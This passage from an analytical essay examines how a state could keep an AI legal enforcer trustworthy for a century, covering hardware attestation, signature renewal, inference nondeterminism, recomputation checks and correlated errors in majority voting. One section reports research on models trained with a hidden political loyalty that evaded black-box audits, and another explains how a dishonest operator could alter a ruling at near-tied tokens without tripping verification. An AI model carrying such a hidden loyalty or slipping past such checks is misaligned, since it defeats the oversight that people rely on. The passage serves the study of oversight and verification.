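The exchange depends on a root of trust, a component that the inspector has to accept without further evidence. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the root of trust in an NVIDIA GPU is circuitry on the chip that verifies a key fused into the GPU during manufacture. The GPU then runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Whoever controls NVIDIA's signing key could therefore approve different firmware. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers could also forge evidence if they compromised the process that puts keys into the chips.

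This matters for the charter state because its chips come from abroad. A foreign government might force a supplier to sign altered firmware or to certify a key that belongs to no real chip. The inspector faces the same danger if the supplier is friendly to the charter state. Requiring matching evidence from two unrelated makers' machines would make such fraud harder, but it would also mean supporting two kinds of hardware.

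The makers also run services that inspectors use. NVIDIA has one that verifies GPU reports, one that supplies reference values for genuine firmware and one that provides the current status of certificates. Intel describes a combined check that uses both its own verifier and NVIDIA's, in which the GPU's evidence is compared against values that NVIDIA stores. Certificates also expire, and a maker that has moved on to newer products may not renew them. If the company closed, its old chips could still sign reports, but nobody could issue updated firmware values or announce that a key had leaked.

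The charter state can reduce its dependence on the maker. Birkholz and colleagues describe verifiers that store the keys of particular devices, and owners who certify their own devices. The state could record each machine's key on delivery, keep its own copies of the firmware values and let foreign inspectors do the same. It could then keep checking its machines after the maker was gone. But it would still have to assume that the maker built the chips honestly and that nobody had since extracted a key.

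### Physical access

In 2025, several academic teams with physical access to servers defeated the protections of leading secure processors from Intel and AMD. In some cases they obtained the secret keys used for attestation, which would let an attacker produce reports that look genuine. Both companies replied that their products were not designed to resist attacks requiring this kind of physical access. An earlier NVIDIA white paper similarly promises protection against "basic physical attacks" but excludes sophisticated ones, along with denial of service.

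The vendors' reply is reasonable for their usual customer, a company that rents computers from a large cloud provider and worries mainly about hackers or other customers. The provider has little reason to tamper with its own machines and would risk its reputation by doing so. But for a foreign inspector, the party most likely to cheat is the charter state's government, which owns the five buildings.

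The state can therefore rely on attestation of its own machines much more than a neighbour can. Birkholz and colleagues likewise say that an owner may trust a device on its own premises but not one that someone else holds. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) also connects low-cost physical attacks to the question of who should host the hardware. A treaty between the charter state and its neighbours would probably need resident inspectors, sealed rooms or machines under joint guard. Attestation would not replace the inspectors, but it would reduce what they had to watch.

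### Cryptography over a century

Hash functions and signatures weaken as mathematicians find better attacks and computers get faster. The hash function SHA-1 became a US federal standard in 1995. Ten years later, researchers published a faster way to find a collision, meaning two different files with the same hash. In 2017, a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced an actual collision. The US standards agency, NIST, has since told users to stop relying on SHA-1 by the end of 2030.

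An attacker who can find collisions can create two files with the same hash, but matching the hash of an existing file remains impractical, even for SHA-1. The charter state is therefore most at risk before it approves a model. A builder who could find collisions might prepare a good model and a bad one with the same hash, have the state approve the good one, and swap in the bad one later. For SHA-256, finding a collision by trial would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, and no practical shortcut is known.

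Most digital signatures in use today depend on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve, which would let an attacker work out the private key from the public one. In August 2024, NIST published its first standards for signatures designed to resist quantum attacks. One relies only on the strength of hash functions, which quantum computers are expected to weaken much less.

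The state can easily replace an old signature while the old method is still secure. Officials check the file against its hash and signature, compute a new hash, sign it and the old record with the new method, and enter the result in a dated public log. If they wait until someone can forge the old signature, they can no longer tell whether the file is the original. If each method lasted 22 years, the time between SHA-1 becoming a standard and someone producing a collision, the state would have to do this at least four times in the century. Each renewal would also give insiders a chance to substitute another file, so several independent parties should repeat the check.

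The enforcer's rulings need the same care if people are to rely on them decades later. A hash tree over each day's million rulings would leave one hash a day to sign, or about 36,500 over the whole term, so renewing the signatures would take little work. But if the hash function itself became unsafe, the state would have to rehash its whole archive of rulings and reasons.

A chip's attestation key is much harder to renew, because the maker fixes it in the hardware. Most protected processors now in use sign their reports with elliptic-curve keys, which a quantum computer could break. Once that became possible, a forged report would look the same as a real one, and the state would have to replace the machines even if they still worked.

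### A loyalty present at approval

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that someone could build an AI system with a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve the law while covertly advancing the interests of a person or small group. They consider the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk. A chief executive could direct AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors.

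If the charter enforcer had such a loyalty when the state approved it, every safeguard described so far would preserve that loyalty. Scrubbing would repair any damage to the loyalty, and inspectors at all five sites would find the correct hash. An official who learned of it and tried to remove it would set off the same alarms as an attacker.

The state would therefore have to find the loyalty before approval, and experiments suggest that questioning the model may not be enough. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model, to encourage extreme and harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that favoured that politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of test conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations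 that lacked the trigger or involved another politician.

The researchers then tried five ways of drawing out the loyalty, using only the model's responses. None worked when the auditors did not know which politician was involved, even if they knew what triggered the behaviour. When they did know the politician, the highest success rate for any model was 17 per cent. An automated auditing program also failed to reliably distinguish the trained models from the originals unless it knew both the politician and the trigger.

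Inspecting the training data worked better. Another AI model rated samples of 100 training conversations for worrying signs. When about one conversation in 32 was part of the attack, one of the three highest-rated conversations came from it, and Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. These numbers are very small. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more skilful attacker could disguise the data, and that the loyalty they trained into their own model was less reliable outside the conditions they trained it for.

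A rarer trigger would be even harder to find. If the enforcer favoured its secret master in one ruling in a billion, it would do so in about 36 rulings over the century, possibly including the one that decided a coup. An examiner who tried a million random cases would have about one chance in a thousand of seeing a biased ruling.

Examiners with access to the model's internal workings may do better. *AuditBench* (2026), a comparison of auditing tools on models with hidden behaviours, describes an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a planted objective. But *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) notes that common methods for finding hidden triggers either assume the trigger takes a particular form or need labelled examples of the bad behaviour. Examiners of a new enforcer might not know the trigger's form or have such examples.

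Imamura proposes a way to tie the results of such examinations to a specific model. A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does, so he runs automated audits inside protected hardware, which signs a statement linking the hash of the audited material to the result. An outsider can then rely on the result without seeing the material, which could be source code or a model's weights. His prototype covers only a security scan of Python code. He warns that a developer could run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so the outsider should specify the tests in advance. Even then, a signed result is only as reliable as the test. Lamerton and Roger's models would have passed most of the tests they faced and received valid certificates.

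The state should therefore sign and store the training data along with the weights, and keep a signed record of how the builders used the data. Examiners in the thirtieth year could then examine the exact model their predecessors approved, using better methods. If they found a hidden loyalty, the state would need a lawful way to replace an enforcer that it had designed to resist replacement.

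## Making copies give the same answers on different machines

The five sites can rule differently on the same case even after an inspector confirms that they all loaded the approved weights. Two machines with identical weights, prompts and settings often produce different text, because they add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. Engineers can remove these differences on one type of chip and have come close across several, but the fixes slow the model down. The charter state has to decide how many differing rulings it will accept, and anyone who checks a ruling by recomputing it has to allow for the same differences.

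### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,230 and 4 first, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real chips work in binary and keep more digits, but their totals depend on order in the same way. In a September 2025 essay, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, although the exact sum is zero.

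Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, in which each output is the sum of many products, often thousands. A kernel, a small program that performs one such operation on a GPU, splits the sum into parts, computes them at the same time and combines the results. The software picks a kernel to suit the chip, so different chips add in different orders. NVIDIA's multiplication circuits also round in undocumented ways that vary between chip generations. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a sum of four products whose exact value is 0.002, which NVIDIA's A100 chip computes as 0.0020 and its L40S computes as 0. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) notes that, according to NVIDIA's documentation, no routine in cuDNN, one of the company's main software libraries, guarantees bit-for-bit identical results across chip designs.

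Even two identical chips can give different answers, depending on how busy they are. A server normally processes several requests together in a batch, and a kernel may split its sums differently for a batch of 11 than for a batch of 10. Thinking Machines Lab found that a server given exactly the same set of requests returns the same results, but users of a busy server can't control the other requests. The lab also found that text generation by a language model almost never depends on the random order in which parallel processors finish, which many engineers had blamed for the differences. In the charter state, a ruling could depend on how many unrelated cases the site was handling at that moment.

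### How one token changes the rest

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every possible token, and at temperature zero, which removes chance from the choice, it always takes the one with the highest score. Rounding can change the choice only if the top two scores nearly tie. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between them at 2.6 million positions in text from three small models. At a typical position, the top token was more than 50 times as likely as the second. At about 1 per cent of positions, though, it was at most 10 per cent likelier, and moving to a different chip typically changed that ratio by about 6 per cent.

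Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a change in one affects the ones after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, ran them again under a normal load, and compared the first 512 tokens of each answer. Many answers matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most hardly matched at all.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

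Both versions are true, and most such changes are probably harmless. But in a ruling, the near tie might be between "lawful" and "unlawful", or between two precedents that lead to different reasoning. Longer answers are also more likely to differ. If each token has a chance p of differing, a text of L tokens contains at least one difference with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. For p of one in 10,000, that is about 10 per cent for 1,000 tokens and 63 per cent for 10,000. An enforcer that reasons at length before it rules would therefore diverge more often than one that answers briefly.

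### Kernels that always add in the same order

Kernels that split each sum the same way regardless of batch size remove the differences between batches. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to such kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. These kernels are slower, however. A smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for a similar mode in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

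The slowdown can be larger when only some requests need a reproducible answer. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and output fell to 415 tokens a second. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text with the faster ordinary kernels, then replays short stretches of it in a fixed arrangement and discards everything after the first mismatch. More than half of requests needed no correction. The charter state needs determinism for every ruling, so it would gain less from LLM-42 than a commercial service would.

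Deterministic modes also have gaps. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the modes in SGLang and in vLLM, another popular serving program, by comparing the models' raw scores bit by bit. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of four configurations passed every test. The fourth failed one test, in which the scores it computed while writing a text matched those from processing the finished text in one go in only 3 of 384 cases. With Google's Gemma3-4B, all four configurations failed some cases in every category.

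Qin and colleagues then built an engine, Vosti, with a machine-checked proof that the same request always gets the same scores. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. But the proof assumes a fixed chip, compiler and number format, and Vosti runs on a single GPU, whereas the enforcer, at a terabyte, would need about eight. It also doesn't cover models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, a common design for large models, in which other people's requests can sometimes affect the calculation. Nor does the proof show that the answers are right, since, as Qin and colleagues point out, an engine that always returned the same meaningless token would also be deterministic.

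Agreement between different chips is harder. Cooper and colleagues ran four sets of test problems on three generations of NVIDIA chips. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, between 31 and 100 per cent of problems, depending on the model and the test, produced different text on at least one pair of chips. An earlier method that calculates in 32 bits cut this to 0.51 per cent or less. More precision will never eliminate the problem, because the share of positions in the text where rounding could change the chosen token shrinks only in proportion to the rounding error, so ten times the precision leaves about a tenth as many changes.

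The team's own kernels fix the order of every addition and use only operations whose results an international standard specifies to the last bit. These kernels ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than the 32-bit method. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, all three chips produced identical text. In the other, one of 381,426 tokens differed, which the researchers traced to a part of the model whose kernels they had not replaced. The final answer was unchanged.

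They also found a difference unrelated to arithmetic. One model's standard prompt template inserts the current date, and when a test run continued past midnight, up to 37.6 per cent of prompts gave different text. Deterministic kernels guarantee the same output only for identical input. The charter enforcer could therefore rule differently on identical complaints received on different days, unless the state keeps the date and any other irrelevant information out of the prompt.

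### A fleet with three kinds of hardware

Anthropic serves its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made some answers worse in August and early September that year. The company attributes all of the faults to its infrastructure, so checking the weights would presumably not have revealed them.

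One fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first, but a routine change to the company's load balancing raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. A user whose request had gone to the wrong kind of server was likely to have the next one sent there too.

The other two faults arose on TPUs. In one, a wrong setting occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other goes back to December 2024, when engineers found that the most likely token was sometimes dropped at temperature zero and added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. Some steps ran in 16 bits and others in 32, so they could pick different tokens as most likely. The engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing that they had fixed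 the cause, but this exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. The deeper bug returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. User complaints prompted the investigation, but they were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. People subject to an enforcer's rulings would be less likely to notice a decline, since few of them would ever see two sites decide the same case. Attestation would not have caught the third fault either, because the servers were running the software Anthropic intended. The charter state would do better to send the same cases to all five sites every day and compare the results.

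### Quantization

When an operator quantizes a model to 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. The software chooses a step size for each group of weights, say 0.1, divides every weight by it and rounds to the nearest whole number between −8 and 7. A weight of 0.234 becomes 2, and the model then calculates with 0.2. If the enforcer's terabyte consists of 16-bit weights, a 4-bit version would occupy about 250 gigabytes and need roughly a quarter as much GPU memory.

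These errors are far larger than those from the order of addition, and deterministic kernels reproduce them on every machine. They also may not show up in a test score. Suppose quantization changed one ruling in 1,000. On an exam of 1,000 cases, the score would move up or down by about one case, much less than it would vary between one set of 1,000 cases and another. In the charter state, the same change would alter 1,000 rulings a day.

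The altered rulings would probably be mostly ones that were nearly tied, since those are the choices a small error in the weights tends to change. A refusal that the model makes by a wide margin should survive. The charter's hardest cases, such as the repair drones, are likely to be among the close ones. Examiners would therefore learn more by giving both versions the same cases and counting every changed ruling than by comparing averages. The cases would need to include requests that the enforcer ought to refuse, questions about the charter's principles, and situations that almost never arise.

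Such a comparison can show how often the two versions differ, but not which one the founders would prefer. The simplest policy is to choose the number format first, and then examine, approve and sign the version that will run. This also stops a builder who knows how the state plans to round the weights from getting approval for a model that behaves well only before rounding.

### Checking a ruling by recomputing it

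An inspector who has a copy of the weights can check a ruling without trusting the state's machines. The state records the exact input, the settings, the random seed and the ruling. The inspector's computer then processes the whole text in one pass to get the model's scores at every position, which is three to five times faster than generating the ruling again. If both machines calculate identically, every token must be the one that the inspector's machine would have chosen, and a single mismatch proves that something is wrong. The check requires one-pass processing to give the same results as generating the text token by token, and Qin and colleagues found that some deterministic modes do not meet this requirement.

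Without identical arithmetic, the inspector has to tolerate some mismatches. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes how to set the tolerance. When a model chooses tokens at random, many servers add random noise gᵢ to the score ℓᵢ of each possible token i and choose the token with the largest total, zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ, where T is the temperature. The inspector reruns the model with the same seed, which reproduces the noise. For each token in the text, the inspector calculates δ, the gap between the largest total and the total of the token that actually appears. If the two machines agree, δ is zero. Rounding differences occasionally make it slightly positive, and a different model makes it large more often. The inspector averages δ over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold taken from honest runs.

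In their tests, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and the method reliably distinguished a 4-bit version of a model from the original within 300 tokens. Its sensitivity depends on how much the honest machines differ. For one 30-billion-parameter model, the researchers set the threshold using honest runs on two types of NVIDIA chip. With that threshold, the check did not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens once every 100 tokens. When the hardware was the same on both sides, it detected both faults within a few thousand tokens. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps also restored much of the lost sensitivity.

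The method suits an inspector looking for a persistent fault, but a dishonest operator of the enforcer may want to change only one ruling. The operator could find a position where two tokens are almost equally likely, choose the less likely one and let the model continue. The inspector's machine processes the ruling as written, so every later token would follow naturally from the altered one and δ would return to about zero. If the gaps that Cooper and colleagues measured are typical, a ruling of 1,000 tokens has about ten positions where the most likely token is at most 10 per cent likelier than the second. The operator could try all ten and keep the ruling he preferred. Badash and colleagues also warn that a malicious provider could hide harmful changes in the margin that inspectors allow for hardware. Exact arithmetic would remove that margin, and this is a stronger reason for the state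 to pay for exact arithmetic than the occasional divergence between honest machines.

Inspectors would need to recompute only a sample of the rulings. If they checked one in 100, chosen at random after the state had committed to its records, an operator who altered 300 rulings would have about a 5 per cent chance of escaping notice. A single altered ruling would escape notice 99 per cent of the time, so inspectors should check every major ruling.

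If the state refuses to give its neighbours the weights, it could in principle give them a cryptographic proof that it did the calculation correctly, without revealing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 1,000-token ruling would take about a month. For now, a jointly guarded computer with its own copy of the weights is more practical.

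### How many tests show agreement

To measure agreement, the state could give two machines the same cases, with the same prompt, settings and seed, and count the cases in which their decisions differ. It should record differences in wording separately, because differently worded rulings can reach the same decision. For a vote among copies, only the decision has to match, but for recomputation the wording matters too.

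If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance that n independent tests all agree is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. So if n tests produce no disagreement, the state can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that fewer than one ruling in a million differs, it needs about three million tests with no disagreement, or about 4.7 million with one.

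| Rate of disagreement | Divergent rulings a day | Over 100 years | Tests needed, all agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 36.5 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 3.65 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 36,500 | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 every 2.7 years | about 37 | 3 billion |

Each test requires two rulings, so three million tests would take all hundred instances six days, and three billion would take more than 16 years. For disagreement rates below about one in a million, the state would have to rely on arithmetic that is identical by design and use tests mainly to look for mistakes in the design.

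Cooper and colleagues found one differing token among 381,426 in their experiment, but the rate is much higher when measured per ruling. Taken at face value, their result implies that 0.26 per cent of 1,000-token rulings, or 2,600 rulings a day, would contain a different token. The true rate is very uncertain because the estimate rests on a single event, and it could be as high as one token in 80,000. Tokens from the same answer aren't independent, which widens the uncertainty further.

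The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble the enforcer's real work. If copies agreed on three million routine licensing disputes, that would be little evidence that they would agree during an attempted coup. The state could sample from its actual cases to estimate the overall rate of disagreement, then run a second test on cases where the enforcer's two leading options were close, since most disagreements will occur there.

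### Moving to new chips

Over a century, the state will have to move the enforcer to new chips many times, and each move could change its rulings. One solution is emulation, in which software on a new chip imitates the old chip's arithmetic bit for bit. Badash and colleagues worked out from experiments how three generations of NVIDIA chips round and add. For example, the newest adds 16 products in one step, while the oldest adds them in two groups of eight. Their simulators exactly reproduced the chips' results on 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices.

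Emulation is slow. On an ordinary Apple processor, one multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds, a rate of about 1.4 billion elementary steps a second. At that rate, if the enforcer has half a trillion weights and uses all of them for every token, it would take about six minutes per token and four days for a ruling of 1,000 tokens. A court could replay one disputed ruling this way, but not the million rulings the state issues each day. Badash and colleagues expect a GPU version to be faster, and chips fifty years from now may be faster still. The simulators don't yet cover a whole model. Engineers also need working examples of a chip to discover how it rounds, so the state should have its current chips studied early and store the findings with the weights.

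The alternative is to rewrite the software so that it doesn't depend on the details of any particular chip. *Verde* (2025) describes a library that reimplements common machine-learning operations and controls the order of every floating-point step on any hardware. Cooper and colleagues' kernels follow the same principle. Any future chip that follows the arithmetic standard should then give the same bits, although they note that it is not yet settled whether this works across chips from different makers. Whole-number arithmetic is another possibility, because adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order doesn't matter. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* claims this advantage for 8-bit models on ARM processors, the kind found in most phones.

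Choosing fixed-order software is much easier before the enforcer is approved than after. If the state examines and approves an enforcer that already runs on such software, every later machine has exact answers to match. If it approves one that runs on the fastest software of the day, later machines will have to imitate the quirks of old chips, or some rulings will change.

If exact agreement is impossible, the state has to prevent small changes from adding up. Suppose it replaces its hardware every five years, and each new generation differs from the last on one ruling in 10,000. After 20 replacements, the enforcer could differ from the original on one ruling in 500, or 2,000 a day, despite having passed every test. The state should therefore compare each generation with the first one. It could do this by storing three million cases from the first year, which would take only 30 gigabytes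 at 10 kilobytes of reasons each.

Old cases would not cover new situations, and after the last original chip failed, only an emulator could show how the first enforcer would have ruled on them. At today's speed, about 420 processors could emulate 100 rulings a day. Showing that the newest machines differ from the first on fewer than one ruling in 10,000 would take 30,000 tests without a disagreement, which those processors would need 300 days to complete.

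## Outvoting faulty copies

A flipped bit, a tampered machine or a misleading case file can make one instance rule wrongly when the other 99 would have ruled correctly. The state can guard against this by giving each case to several instances and adopting the majority's ruling, much as it repairs a stored bit by comparing copies. This works well when copies fail for separate reasons but does little when they fail for the same reason, and copies of one model share most of their possible reasons for failure.

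### Two out of three

Suppose three instances each decide whether a police action was lawful, and each has a chance p of being wrong, independently of the others. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

A majority vote of three is wrong less often than a single instance if 3p² − 2p³ is less than p. This simplifies to (1 − p)(1 − 2p) > 0, which holds whenever p is below one half. Above one half, voting increases the error rate, and adding voters increases it further. If each instance is wrong 60 per cent of the time, a vote of three is wrong about 65 per cent of the time and a vote of 101 about 98 per cent.

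With p at 0.01, the vote is wrong about 0.0003 of the time. That would cut the enforcer's wrong rulings from 10,000 to about 300 out of a million a day. Voting would also triple the computation, and the state's hundred instances are already fully occupied. The state would need 300 instances to vote on every ruling, or would have to reserve voting for the most important cases.

### Failures with a single cause

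A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause makes several copies fail together. In a simple model, a fixed share of each copy's failures affects all the copies at once, and the rest occur independently. If that share is 10 per cent and each copy fails with probability 0.01, all three copies fail together from a common cause with probability 0.001. Independent failures, at 0.009 per copy, make the majority vote fail with probability of about 0.00024. The total is about 0.0012, four times the figure for fully independent copies. The vote therefore fails about 8 times less often than a single copy, instead of 34 times less often.

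The table gives the number of wrong rulings per million, when each instance alone would get 10,000 wrong.

| Instances voting | All failures independent | 10 per cent of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 298 | 1,240 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,007 | 10,000 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Going from three copies to seven removes nearly all the remaining errors in the first case but only a fifth in the second, because adding copies doesn't reduce the 1,000 shared errors.

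Identical frozen copies that process the same input belong in the last column. If the state uses the exact arithmetic described in the previous section, three instances with the same weights, prompt, case file and random seed will write the same ruling. Their vote can still expose a problem confined to one machine, such as a memory fault or an altered prompt. Machines that are working correctly should never differ, so a single dissent is more useful as an alarm than as a vote. But voting can't catch the model's misunderstanding of the charter, because all three copies share it.

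Randomness in how a model words its answers hardly changes this. For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that had to approve or reject claims, computer programs and solutions to mathematical problems. They modelled each vote as a hidden score that either passes a cutoff or does not, and estimated the correlation between two voters' scores. For repeated samples from the same model, the median correlation was 1.00, and a vote of three samples was barely better than a single sample.

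Voting came to software from hardware, where it works better. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that duplicating hardware can greatly improve reliability because parts wear out independently, but that the same doesn't automatically follow for design faults. The US Space Shuttle's designers planned for both kinds of fault. Four of its five main computers ran the same flight software and compared results, so three could outvote one that broke down. A software mistake would have affected all four at once, so the fifth computer ran a backup program that another company wrote separately, and the crew could switch to it.

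### Twenty-seven programmers

The Shuttle's fifth computer was useful only if the two teams had made different mistakes. In the 1980s many engineers assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran it on a million more.

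Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times if their failures had been independent. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can cause errors at the limited precision the program used. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people go wrong in the same places. They also suggest that testing may catch the unusual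 faults first and leave the common ones behind. If so, examining the charter enforcer thoroughly before approval would leave it with fewer faults, but a second model would share a larger proportion of them.

Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covered one small program and concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

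In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the test with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On the next million tests, two or more of those 48 failed together 429 times, when 115 such failures were expected. A common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

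Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 tests in a million on average, and a vote of three programs failed 131. If failures had been independent, the average for a vote of three would have been below one. The benefit came mainly from limiting the effect of the worst programs. One of them failed 10,469 times by itself, but no vote of three failed more than 419 times.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at very high levels of reliability, no experiment could justify assuming that failures are independent. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a vote fails less than once in a billion rulings takes about three billion checks without a failure.

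### Language models that make the same mistakes

The charter state could use models from different companies to get voters that fail for different reasons, but measurements suggest that this would give less independence than the number of companies implies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but even after allowing for that, accurate models shared more of their errors than inaccurate ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*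 (2025) found the same trend in 130 models.

Recent models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. On one set of 400 pairs, each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. A standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, which here is about 1.4. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, a limit that *Odds Law* (2026) also derives, so even a thousand judges this similar would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. This equivalent number describes how much the vote share varies and does not predict accuracy, but accuracy hardly rose either,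 with the majority right 93.3 per cent of the time and the average judge 92 per cent.

The test closest to the enforcer's work uses legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. On questions that several models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, so the researchers conclude that voting does not help. That is a little harsh, because the panel included models that were right only about 60 per cent of the time, and the majority still beat the average member, which scored about 75 per cent. Identifying the best model in advance would also require questions with settled answers, and an enforcer will often face questions that are not settled.

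Some of the shared failures had causes that would affect every voter in the charter state too. Several questions depended on court decisions more recent than the models' training data, and the models systematically avoided answers such as "none of the above" in favour of a plausible concrete option. Shared conventions cause similar failures. On about 2 to 3 per cent of the science problems in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), all four models agreed on a wrong answer. In one case they all gave the energy of a reaction per mole when the expected answer was per gram, an error that counting votes could not have detected.

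Human judges may be less likely to make the same errors as one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Nine human judges who differ in age, training and politics could therefore check one another better than nine instances of one AI system, even if each instance is more accurate than each judge.

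How much a large panel can achieve depends on how often its members err as well as on how alike they are. Li and Hai derive the error that remains when a majority vote has unlimited members, each correct with probability a (above one half) and with hidden scores correlated at ρ:

error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In their data, models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6. At that level, voters who are each wrong 20 per cent of the time still leave a majority that is wrong about 14 per cent of the time. Voters who are each wrong 1 per cent of the time would leave about 0.13 per cent, if the correlation stayed the same on easier cases. The charter's hardest questions, on which any model is likely to be unsure, are where the vote would help least.

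Choosing different kinds of models reduces the overlap in their errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models generate text by measuring how much a compression program saves when it compresses their outputs together. On a scale where zero is chance, the least different pairs scored 0.167 for shared failures and the most different pairs scored 0.086. Hossain and colleagues found that strong and weak judges shared few errors. But a majority vote of six strong and five weak judges was right 91.5 per cent of the time, less often than the three strong judges alone.

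### One set of goals or several

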